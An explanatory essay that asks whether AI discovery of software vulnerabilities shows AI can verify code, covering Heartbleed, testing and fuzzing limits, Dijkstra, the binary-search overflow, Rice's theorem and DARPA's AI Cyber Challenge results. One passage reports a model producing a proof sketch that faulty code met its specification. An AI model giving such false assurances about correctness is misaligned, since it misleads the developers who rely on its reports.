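# What AI discovery of software vulnerabilities shows about AI as a checker of code

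## How software is checked, and the argument from AI bug-finding

Software verification means establishing that a program does what it should. People have long done this with fairly narrow tools. Since about 2024 they have also used systems built on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and code. These systems now find previously unknown security flaws in some of the most heavily tested programs, including the database engine SQLite, the browser Firefox and the file-transfer tool curl. They have also competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of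 vulnerabilities within weeks, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

AI may be getting better at verification, as some observers infer from discoveries like these, but a list of discoveries is not enough to show it.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and the people who handle them

A bug is any flaw in a program, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw should not count as a vulnerability if it gives an attacker no extra access, takes nothing out of service and breaks no security policy. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program also runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each confirmed vulnerability normally gets its own identifier, called a CVE, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

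Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) is a familiar example. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many websites used in 2014 to provide the encrypted connections that browsers mark with a padlock. OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sent a short message and the other returned it to show that the connection was still alive. Each message included a figure for its own length, and OpenSSL did not check that the figure was correct. If it was too high, a server could send back more than it had received, adding whatever lay next to the message in its memory. The flaw went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years and exposed an estimated half a million secure servers (DARPA 2016). Wheeler (2014) notes in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that the repair took only a few lines of code.

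Reports of such flaws go to maintainers, the people who are responsible for an open-source project and decide whether to accept a report. A project usually has very few of them. When Heartbleed came to light, one person was working on OpenSSL full-time. Maintainers (or a company's security staff) first do triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, whether the flaw is a vulnerability, and how severe it is. Then somebody has to write the fix. This is why Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, a post from Google, describe more discoveries as an added burden on maintainers.

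Severity ratings depend partly on convention. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, explains its scale in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. A flaw rates "high" if ordinary browsing could trigger it, "moderate" if the victim would also have to take unusual steps, and "low" if it is little more than a nuisance. Mozilla's engineers generally judge severity by the kind of crash, without building an attack to see whether one would work. They also file many internally found bugs under a single CVE, so bug counts and CVE counts can differ widely.

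### Checking code before language models

Heartbleed is also a useful guide to the older methods of checking, because several of them had a chance to catch it.

The oldest method is human review, in which other programmers read the code and give an opinion, in the form of comments, objections or approval. OpenSSL's developers had several people review their work, as Wheeler acknowledges in a summary of his analysis, but the Heartbleed flaw got through. Review also uncovered the flaw in March 2014, when Neel Mehta and his colleagues at Google were reading the source code. Reviewers can in principle notice anything a person can understand, including a missing check, but they have trouble staying attentive. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thinks people are bad at code review because they get bored.

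Tests run the program on chosen inputs, compare each result with the right answer, and output a pass or a fail. Most developers write tests for correct input, since that is what ordinary users send, but attackers send malformed input. Wheeler calls test suites made up mostly of correct input "mostly-positive" and considers them practically useless for security. Measuring how much of the code the tests run would not have helped much with Heartbleed either, because the problem was a missing check, and a coverage tool can only flag existing lines that no test has run. Testing every input is infeasible even for a program that adds two 64-bit numbers, which Wheeler calculates would take an ordinary processor about 13.5 sextillion years.

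Static analysis tools read code without running it and look for known bad patterns. One common technique traces data from where an outsider can supply it to operations where bad data could do damage. The tools produce a list of warnings, each tied to a place in the code, and some of the warnings are false. Most of these tools missed Heartbleed, although it belonged to a well-known class of flaw that they specifically look for. Lippert (2014), in *Heartbleed and static analysis*, conceded that Coverity's analyzer did not detect such flaws and announced that the company had added a rule for them. Another firm's tool flagged Heartbleed after its engineers turned on a slow, thorough mode for the right stretch of code. Wheeler does not count this as a success because the engineers already knew where to look. He found one existing tool that could have caught Heartbleed without special settings.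 The others relied on shortcuts to finish in reasonable time, and OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for the shortcuts to work.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Many memory errors cause no visible crash, so testers usually add a sanitizer, extra checking code that stops the program as soon as it makes a defined error, such as reading memory it has already freed. When fuzzing finds a failure, it produces the input that triggered it, which anyone can use to reproduce the failure. In April 2014, the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed vulnerability with a new extension to its fuzzer, independently of Google. A year later, Hanno Boeck found it again with the fuzzer AFL and a sanitizer. AFL's author, Michal Zalewski, replied that he tries to be skeptical of claims like this, and Wheeler (2015), in *Re: Hanno Boeck found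 Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, agreed that his skepticism was fair.

Fuzzing has since become routine. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz covers more than 1,300 open-source projects, but serious flaws can survive years of fuzzing. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 new vulnerabilities found in GStreamer, a multimedia framework, after it had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. The fuzzers had been reaching only about 19 percent of GStreamer's code. Fuzzers can also miss flaws in code they do reach. In another example, a fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times without hitting the single value that makes it divide by zero.

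Unlike the other methods described here, formal verification normally aims to cover every possible input. It produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago outline one variety, model checking, which involves defining the specification, reducing the program to a simpler model, and checking the model against the specification. Formal verification is also the most laborious of these methods, because somebody has to write the specification and most existing software was not written with proofs in mind.

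### How a language-model agent hunts for flaws

Automated bug-hunting is older than language models. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, seven machines spent more than eight hours finding and patching flaws in software the organizers had written for the event. Language models added the ability to read ordinary code together with its comments and documentation, and so infer what its programmers intended. Stenberg values AI tools that detect when a comment doesn't match the code beside it.

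By itself, a language model takes a prompt and returns an answer. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It observes the current state, picks an action such as searching the code or running a program, and uses the result to decide what to do next. It may repeat this loop many times before it reports anything.

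In an early success in 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's vulnerability research team, published parts of the agent's log. The researchers had given the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. It read the change, identified a possible error in how SQLite handled certain constraints in database queries, and adapted one of SQLite's own tests to check for it. The test failed only because it needed a module that this copy of the program lacked. The agent then searched the code for a substitute and wrote a new query, which made the program stop at one of its internal checks. The flaw was slightly different from the one the agent was looking for, but the agent used the crash to work out the cause and wrote an accurate report.

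Google's team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but did not find it in 150 CPU-hours. Existing fuzzing setups had mostly left out the relevant component or used an older version of it, and the team thought a fuzzer built specifically for SQLite would probably do at least as well as their agent.

By 2026 the instructions were simpler and the scale much larger. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask an agent, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. One agent first ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. Each agent reads the code, identifies a possible vulnerability, and runs the program to check whether it is real, repeating this as needed. Another agent reviews the reports and filters out trivial ones.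 A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

Running tests seems to matter a great deal. Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws just by reading the code, but gave up on scaling this because of false alarms. Agents that could write and run their own test cases discarded many of their wrong guesses before a person saw them.

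Each run ends with either a bug report or the answer that no bug exists. A report comes with a demonstration that others can repeat, but a "no bug" answer comes with nothing comparable, so readers have to decide how far to trust it. Reports also need interpretation. SANS, a security training organization, notes that someone still has to understand what a tool's output means, whether it is a warning, a crash or a plausible description of an attack.

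### Why the quality of checking matters

The same AI technology that searches code for flaws also writes code, and it works unsupervised on increasingly long tasks. A programmer can read a ten-line function, but a day's work handed to AI may produce thousands of lines that no person has read. The programmer can rely on that code only as far as a person or a program can check it. Lawfare argues that, as a result, traditional ways of judging security, such as counting bugs, reviewing code and tracing what the people who wrote it intended, are becoming less effective. The security consultancy SRLabs says that AI-written code compiles and passes its tests, but that reviewers must work out what a change is for before they can say whether it is safe.

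If AI could also check the code, much of this difficulty would go away. In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2024) imagined development tools that remove all the easily findable vulnerabilities before software ships, though not all vulnerabilities. Mozilla went further after Claude Mythos Preview identified 271 flaws in Firefox, writing in *The zero-days are numbered* that the "defects are finite" and that defenders could soon "find them all." In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

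### The inference, step by step

Both of them were writing about the contest between attackers and defenders. To get from there to the broader claim that verification is keeping up with AI, one needs five premises:

1. AI finds real flaws that other checks missed.
2. Its reports can be trusted.
3. Its silence is informative: when it finds nothing, there is probably little to find.
4. Its approval of a repair or a program can be relied on.
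5. Its checking improves at least as fast as AI's writing of code.

The conclusion is that verification is keeping up: as AI produces more code, AI can also establish whether that code does what it should.

Premise 1 has strong support from the SQLite and OpenBSD cases and from curl, where Stenberg credits AI tools with finding more than 100 bugs that compilers, analyzers, fuzzers and human audits had missed. But this evidence does not by itself support the other four premises. A tool that finds 100 real flaws may also produce 2,000 false reports, and premise 2 would then fail. The 100 may be nearly all the flaws in the code or a small fraction, and premise 3 depends on which. Premise 4 requires a different skill, because a checker that approves repairs has to reject the wrong ones, including those that pass every test.

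The published evidence is uneven across tasks. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, rates four tasks separately: finding a flaw, confirming it, patching it and checking the patch. Independent parties have confirmed the best results for the first two, but most of the evidence on checking patches comes from the systems' developers. The review grades correctness by precision, the share of delivered results that prove correct, partly because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system misses in real software.

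Premise 5 compares two rates, and a count of discoveries gives at most one of them. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of new CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Either better searching or more flawed code would produce a rise like this. The review also found that severe bugs at least ten years old are being discovered several times more often than before, which suggests better searching, but it could date the faulty code for only a small part of all software. Mozilla, though optimistic, warned that if AI-written programs outgrow human understanding, the complexity of their bugs could grow faster than the ability to find them.

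## Why finding a flaw differs from certifying that there is none

An AI tool's discoveries are easier to back up than its silence or its approval, which concern all the inputs that nobody tried.

A single input can prove that a program fails, and anyone who doubts the result can run the program on that input. In *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer points out that a failed test is itself a proof that the program is incorrect. The opposite claim, that no input makes the program fail, covers every input the program could ever receive. Each successful test rules out failure on only one of them, so even a million successful tests prove much less than one failed test.

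The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the best-known version of this point. Program testing, he wrote, serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" He got there by thinking about a piece of hardware. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which allows 2<sup>54</sup> different multiplications. Each took only tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime. It still had to be capable of all of them, because nobody knew in advance which ones its users would need. (Security makes this worse, because an attacker gets to choose.)

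Dijkstra was talking about black boxes, mechanisms that one can only give inputs and observe. He concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness requires looking inside the box and reasoning about its structure. He also thought the standard had to be very high. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p<sup>N</sup>. For 1,000 parts, each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, that is about 37 percent.

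### A line of code that was wrong for decades

Binary search is a standard way to find a value in a sorted list. The program compares the value with the middle element, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats on the other half. Two variables, `low` and `high`, mark the ends of the part still being searched, and the program computes the middle position as `(low + high) / 2`.

In *Extra, Extra* (2006), Joshua Bloch, an engineer at Google, reported that this line is wrong. The binary search he had written for Java's standard library had contained the flaw for about nine years. The version in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known book by the computer scientist Jon Bentley, also contained it, even though Bentley had proved his program correct and tested it.

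A standard 32-bit integer cannot be larger than 2,147,483,647. If a sum goes past this limit, Java wraps it around to the negative end of the range. Suppose a program has to search positions 1,500,000,000 to 1,600,000,000 of a very long list, and it finds the middle by halving `low + high`. The correct answer is 1,550,000,000. But the sum is 3,100,000,000, which is too large, so the computer stores −1,194,967,296 instead. Half of that is −597,483,648, and no list has an element at that position.

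OpenJDK, the project that maintains the open-source version of Java, still has a bug report containing a program of a few lines that triggers the flaw. The program creates a list of 1,100,000,000 elements, all zero except for a 1 at the end, and searches for the 1. The first five midpoints are correct. At the sixth step `low` is 1,065,625,000 and `high` is 1,099,999,999, so their sum is just over the limit, and the program stops with an error after trying to read a position around minus one billion. Anyone can confirm this by running the program, without trusting the person who filed the report or understanding binary search.

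Ordinary tests miss the flaw because their lists are too short to trigger it. If a list has at most 2<sup>30</sup> elements (about 1.07 billion), neither `low` nor `high` can exceed 2<sup>30</sup> − 1, so their sum does not overflow. Bloch notes that longer lists were inconceivable in the 1980s. They were still awkward to test after the repair. In *Big.java*, a test file for this bug, the Java developer Martin Buchholz warns that a proper test needs too much memory and suggests running it with 25 gigabytes.

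In another sense the flaw was easy to trigger, because about half of all possible pairs in which `low` is no greater than `high` cause an overflow. A tester who tried the midpoint line alone on random pairs would probably have seen a failure within a few attempts. But people normally test the whole search, which means supplying a list, and no number of tests on short lists would produce positions large enough to overflow.

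### What the older proof covered

The usual proof that binary search works depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats its loop. Here the invariant is that if the value is in the list, it lies between positions `low` and `high`. This holds at the start, when `low` and `high` mark the ends of the list. At each step the program looks at the middle element. Because the list is sorted, if that element is too small, so is everything before it, and the program can move `low` to just past the middle. If the element is too large, the program moves `high` to just before the middle. The range shrinks each time, so the search must end.

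All of this requires the midpoint to lie between `low` and `high`. The average of two integers always does if integers can be any size. The proof was therefore valid for mathematical integers, but the program used machine integers, which have a limited size.

Bentley acknowledged the gap in his original 1983 column. Meyer quotes his remark that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards," since it did not rule out errors such as "word overflow." Dijkstra had discussed the general problem even earlier. He observed that his proof of a program that computes remainders by repeatedly doubling a number required exact arithmetic up to twice the size of the input. He advised stating such requirements explicitly, as part of what one is proving.

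The fix is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`. With the numbers above, that is 1,500,000,000 plus 50,000,000, the right answer. The formula also works for every pair of positions. Since `low` is at least zero and no greater than `high`, the difference lies between zero and `high`, and adding half of it to `low` cannot exceed `high`. No step produces a number larger than one the machine already stores. This short argument covers about 2.3 quintillion pairs, which would take 73 years to test at a billion per second.

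Even so, Bloch said only that he strongly suspected the repaired search was free of bugs. His caution was justified, because in 2008 he had to correct a repair he had also suggested for C and C++, after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that the C standard does not define what happens when a sum of two signed integers overflows.

### Sound and complete checkers

A checker can miss a flaw or report one that isn't there. Computer scientists call a checker *sound* for a certain kind of flaw if it reports that a program has no such flaw only when that is true. They call it *complete* if every flaw it reports is real. *Program Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides, notes that checkers generally lack at least one of these properties and often both.

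Soundness and completeness are guarantees, so they are stronger than a good track record. A sound checker has 100 percent recall on every program, meaning it reports every flaw present. A complete checker has 100 percent precision, meaning every flaw it reports is real. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A checker that flags every line of every program is sound, and one that never flags anything is complete.

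Useful sound checkers usually produce some false alarms. Suppose an overflow checker can establish only that `low` and `high` are non-negative 32-bit integers. It has to flag `(low + high) / 2`, and in a general-purpose library that warning would be correct. In a program that never handles more than 100 elements, the same warning is false, and the checker can avoid it only by also tracking the list's length. *In Defense of Soundiness* explains that sound tools stay practical by analyzing a wider range of behavior than the program can actually produce. As a result, some of the errors they report can never happen when the program runs.

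According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, a verification tool reports either that a program is right or that it might be wrong, while a "linting" tool, which looks for common mistakes, reports either that the program is wrong or that it might be right.

Like linters, AI agents that look for vulnerabilities can find flaws but can't certify that a program has none. If an agent reports a crash only after producing an input that causes it, almost none of its crash reports will be false alarms, although people may still disagree about whether a given crash matters. When the agent finds nothing, the program may be correct, or the agent may have missed a flaw.

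### What Rice's theorem rules out

The ideal checker would be sound and complete, and it would always give an answer. In 1951 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no such checker can exist for programs in general. His theorem concerns what programs do when they run, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

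The proof shows that a perfect checker could do something already known to be impossible. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would divide by zero. One could take any program P, guard P's own divisions so that they never divide by zero, and write a new program that runs P and then divides 1 by 0. The new program would divide by zero exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

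The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove particular programs correct, as with the repaired midpoint above. Programmers can make such proofs easier to find by writing in a restricted style or by adding notes, such as invariants, for a proof tool to check. But a checker that has to handle every program must sometimes miss a flaw, raise a false alarm or fail to answer.

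Finding a flaw differs from certifying that there is none even when the searcher has unlimited time. Such a searcher could run a program on the first possible input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. This procedure will eventually find an input that crashes the program if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever without establishing that there is none. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can confirm the absence of crashing inputs for every program that has none. Real computers have finite memory, so a searcher could in principle check all their possible states, but there are far too many for this to help.

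### Checking up to a limit

Some methods cover every input up to a certain size, which is more than trying some inputs but less than proving something about all of them. *ANSI-C Bounded Model Checker User Manual* (Clarke and Kroening, 2003) describes CBMC, a tool that does this for C programs. The user sets a maximum number of iterations for each loop. CBMC then translates the program and the property to check into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some input breaks the property within that limit. A program called a SAT solver looks for a solution. If there is one, CBMC turns it into a counterexample, which is a specific input and the steps that lead from it to the failure. If there is none, no input breaks the property within the limit.

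CBMC also checks whether the limit was high enough. In the manual's example, a binary search over 16 elements, CBMC proves that five rounds are always enough and that the program never reads outside the list. For loops with no natural limit, the user can turn this check off, but then CBMC can only find bugs, not prove that there are none. In another example from the manual, CBMC finds a flaw with a limit of two rounds but not with a limit of one.

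The 16-element example shows how narrow a valid certificate can be. The manual's program used the safe midpoint formula three years before Bloch's post, but CBMC would have passed the faulty one too, because positions in a list of 16 never add up to more than 32. The certificate also covers only the property that the user asked about. The program is written for a list sorted from largest to smallest. Given a list in the more usual order, it would search the wrong half and miss most values, without reading outside the list.

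Asking a narrower question avoids the size limit. Levent Erkok, who maintains a tool for putting such questions to solvers, applied it to the midpoint line alone, without a list. He asked whether any pair of 32-bit integers, with `low` at least zero and `high` at least as large as `low`, makes the calculation overflow. For the old formula, the solver returned a counterexample, with `low` at 1,073,741,832 and `high` at 1,107,296,257. For the repaired formula, it found none and also proved that the result always equals the true midpoint, which Erkok had defined using 64-bit integers so that the definition could not overflow.

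In cases like this, the same search either finds a flaw or certifies that there is none, because a solver that finishes without finding a counterexample has ruled out every possibility. However, solvers do not always finish. The CBMC manual includes a small program that multiplies two 8-bit numbers by shifting and adding, and in 2003 a solver needed 12 minutes to confirm that the program was correct.

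### Cases that blur the line

That small multiplication program has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. If every answer is right, the tests have certified the program, and faster than the solver did. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew this and was exaggerating for effect. Testing, like any other method, can show the absence of bugs if it covers every input, provided that the output depends only on the input (and not, say, on the time of day or on what another part of the program is doing) and the tester can recognize a wrong answer.

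A year of fuzzing without a failure is far from certifying that a program has no flaws. At 1,000 runs per second, a fuzzer tries about 32 billion inputs in a year. If the program accepts inputs of just eight bytes, that is less than two billionths of the possibilities. Good fuzzers choose their inputs cleverly, so the fraction understates what they achieve, but more time may not help them find the flaws they miss. A fuzzer that generates inputs of up to one megabyte will never build a list of a billion elements, so it could run on the old binary search for a century without a failure. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* describes a severe flaw in libwebp, an image library used by Chrome and Safari. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, which Google's extensive fuzzing had not flagged.

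Code reviewers read the program itself, so they are not limited to a sample of inputs. A good reviewer who says "looks good" may have a real argument for why the program always works, but a reviewer who skimmed the code and noticed nothing wrong could give the same verdict. Other people can't tell which is the case, or check the argument, unless the reviewer writes it down.

A written argument that code is correct still needs checking, particularly if a language model wrote it. Category Labs, a company that works on the Monad blockchain, tested this in June 2026 with a bug that had once crashed a computer on its trial network. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty code and a design document, and the model missed the bug. The company then gave the model an exact specification and asked for a detailed sketch of a proof that the code met it. The model produced one, even though the code did not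 meet the specification. When the company asked for a counterexample in the same conversation, the model found the bug. Category Labs says it ran too few trials to support firm conclusions, but it now asks for counterexamples before proofs.

### Silence as evidence

Many programmers find Dijkstra's saying unhelpful. Slides from a testing lecture at the University of Washington call it accurate but "largely immaterial," because the purpose of testing is to build confidence. Ron Jeffries, an advocate of the test-heavy approach Extreme Programming, calls it "completely misleading." In his view no method, including formal proof, gives certainty, but all of them can reduce errors to whatever level people are willing to pay for. The midpoint bug supports his view, since Bentley had proved his program correct and it still failed.

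This objection is strongest when the searcher is good. A fuzzer has to hit an input that fails, while an AI agent can read the code. Anyone who knows how computers store integers can notice that `low + high` might be too large, without running the code on a list of a billion elements. If a searcher almost always finds such flaws when they exist, and a careful search finds none, then there probably are none. People reason the same way when they search a small room for their keys and then decide to look elsewhere.

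A search that finds no flaw can still be evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the flaw if it was there, and somebody has to measure that likelihood for each kind of flaw and each kind of program. An input that triggers a flaw needs no such measurement, because it demonstrates the flaw whether it came from an expert or a lucky guess.

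## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: design, results and what was missed

One way to measure how often a searcher finds existing flaws is to plant flaws in real software and count how many it finds. DARPA did this on a large scale in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which it ran with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025 with systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the final from the systems' source code, the competition database and discussions with all seven teams. Competition organizers and members of three of the teams, including the winner, Team Atlanta, helped write the paper.

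### How the final worked

The final lasted about 143 hours. The organizers sent out 48 scored challenges based on 24 open-source projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project, a library that reads photo metadata, had 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, had 4.9 million. The challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, imitating older flaws, so that no language model could have read about them in training. A few were real flaws the organizers found while preparing. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and none used up either budget.

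Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds inputs to one part of the software so that a fuzzer can test it. Five more challenges had no harnesses, so the organizers left them unscored.

The tasks followed a developer's routine. In the 16 full scans, a system searched an entire project, as a developer might before a release. In the 32 delta scans, it received a change to the code and looked for flaws that the change had introduced. Eight of the delta scans had no planted flaw and gave the systems a chance to find real ones. Some challenges also came with an alert like those from static analysis tools, and the system had to judge whether the alert was real. Finally, the system had to bundle everything that concerned the same flaw, so that a developer would get one report instead of several.

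A system got credit for finding a flaw only if it submitted an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave when the organizers ran it. Such an input earned up to 2 points, a repair up to 6, and a verdict on an alert up to 1. A bundle of these submissions could gain or lose 7 points, depending on whether it was correct. Most of these awards fell by half if the system waited until the deadline.

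The organizers based the points on how much of a developer's time each submission would save, or waste if it was wrong. They also multiplied each team's points on a challenge by a factor that depended on the team's accuracy. Without this factor, a system could have submitted every guess and left the organizers to sort them out. Team Atlanta gives the formula as 1 − (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>, where r is the share of submissions that are correct. A team with 90 percent accuracy lost almost none of its points, one with 50 percent lost about 6 percent of them, and one with 40 percent lost 13 percent.

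This penalty is fairly gentle, probably gentler than a maintainer would be with someone whose reports were wrong half the time. But it decided second place. Theori, a company of AI and security researchers, lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished 8.7 points behind the security firm Trail of Bits, which came second.

### Reconciling the published figures

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. At the award ceremony, DARPA's program manager presented these as 77 and 61 percent of 70 flaws, as the slides in Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, show. The organizers later determined that there had been only 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) therefore carries a correction, and its percentages are 86 and 68. The numbers of flaws found and repaired did not change. The same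 article describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws identified, but it is a share of all 63. Of the 54 flaws they found, the systems repaired 80 percent. (How good the repairs were is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

DARPA compares these results with those of the August 2024 semifinal. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems in that round found 22 of the 59 planted flaws (37 percent) and patched 15 (25 percent). The systems clearly improved over the next year, but the comparison is rough because the semifinal used different flaws, covered only five projects and ran the systems in a more restrictive environment.

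Every team's system also found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, and noted that a project's maintainers had found one of them at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues count 25, in 10 projects. Neither source explains the difference, but DARPA was still reporting the flaws to maintainers when it gave its figure, so the later count is probably more complete.

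DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney defines this as the cost of any success, whether a triggering input, a repair, a verdict on an alert or a bundle, so it is not the cost of finding a vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found, including the cost of repairs and all other work.

The $152 figure is hard to reproduce even as a cost per success. It implies nearly 2,400 successes, but the accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' study give about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates. DARPA may have included duplicates in its count. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw.

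### Seven systems together and one alone

The 86 percent is a measure of recall, but it is the recall of seven systems together, and a developer would normally run one.

The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues with Carney's list of the models each team used most. These were 2025 models, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The counts of correct triggering inputs exclude duplicates.

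| Team | Final score | Correct triggering inputs | Share of its triggering inputs that were correct | Spending | Most-used models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 100% | $103,300 | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 90% | $39,600 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 62% | $31,800 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 80% | $75,400 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
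| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 90% | $57,800 | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 91% | $39,800 | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 100% | $7,800 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini |

Team Atlanta had 43 correct inputs, so it found at most 43 of the 63 planted flaws, a recall of 68 percent. Its recall may be lower, because some of those inputs may concern real flaws instead of planted ones. If the 43 include all six real flaws that the team says it found, it found 37 planted flaws, or 59 percent. The middle team had 28 correct inputs, so its recall was at most 44 percent.

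When one system missed a flaw, another often found it. Team Atlanta built similar redundancy into its own entry, which combined several bug-finding systems that worked independently and shared little code, so the others could continue if one failed.

The differences between the teams' results are a weaker measure of their AI than one might expect. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well early on and then stopped scoring, and Lacrosse stopped producing results after the machine that distributed its work ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues could not always tell a weak technique from a broken system, because the teams had uploaded only selected records of their systems' activity. They estimate that a system running only ordinary fuzzing and a simple repair agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

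### What AI added to fuzzing

All seven systems ran conventional fuzzers alongside their language models, so their results do not show directly what the models contributed. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a plain fuzzer on the same 63 planted flaws. They gave it 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, repeated the experiment three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. The fuzzer found 34 of them, or 54 percent.

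This comparison favors the fuzzer in one respect, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that they knew could reach a planted flaw, while the contestants had to spread their effort across 301 harnesses. But the researchers note that the fuzzer might have found more with longer runs or better starting inputs.

The fuzzer found 30 of 40 flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Java programs tend to require elaborately structured inputs, and many of the planted Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The fuzzer also started from poorer sample inputs in Java.

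The contestants found 22 flaws that the fuzzer did not, 8 in C and 14 in Java. This is the best available estimate of what AI added, but the contestants had also improved their fuzzers in other ways, and nobody has rerun their systems without the language models. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the models. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had added little to basic fuzzing except language models, and each still found several of the 22.

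Using more AI did not always lead to more discoveries. The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied mainly on fuzzing and program analysis, with language models in supporting roles such as writing starting inputs. It produced nearly as many correct triggering inputs as Team Atlanta, but spent about $1,100 on models against Team Atlanta's $29,400. It placed sixth because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its points for repairs. Across all the teams, language models accounted for less than a quarter of the spending.

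Fifteen of the 22 additional flaws were found in delta scans, where the system was told which change to examine, and the other seven in searches of a whole project. The changes that contained flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. Most of the evidence for AI's advantage over fuzzing therefore comes from a task similar to reviewing a colleague's change.

### Getting past formats and conditions

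A typical fuzzer changes an input at random and keeps the new version if it makes the program run code that no earlier input had reached. This works well when a program checks its input in small steps, because passing each step runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps partly correct inputs and builds on them. It works poorly when the program accepts only a complete, well-formed input, because an almost correct input reaches no more code than a random one.

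Triggering some of the planted flaws required input in a complicated format. One required a PDF with a particular kind of form embedded in it, another required a spreadsheet, and a flaw in curl required messages in which each field starts with its type and length. Random changes to such input almost always break its structure. A language model can read the code that parses the format and work out what input it expects.

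Most teams had their models write a short Python script to produce the input instead of writing the input directly. This helps when, for example, a program decompresses its input before using it. Changing one byte of compressed data usually ruins all of it, but a script can build the data that the faulty code should receive and then compress it. The contestants' systems reached one flaw of this kind, and others in programs that first decoded web addresses, converted Unicode characters to a standard form, or tested the input against a text pattern or an arithmetic condition.

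In several systems, one agent looked for an input that reached the suspicious line, and another adjusted that input until it triggered the flaw. The agents could read the code, see which parts an input had reached, and in some systems step through the running program with a debugger. They could also follow indirect calls, which a simple search of the code does not reveal because the program chooses which function to call as it runs.

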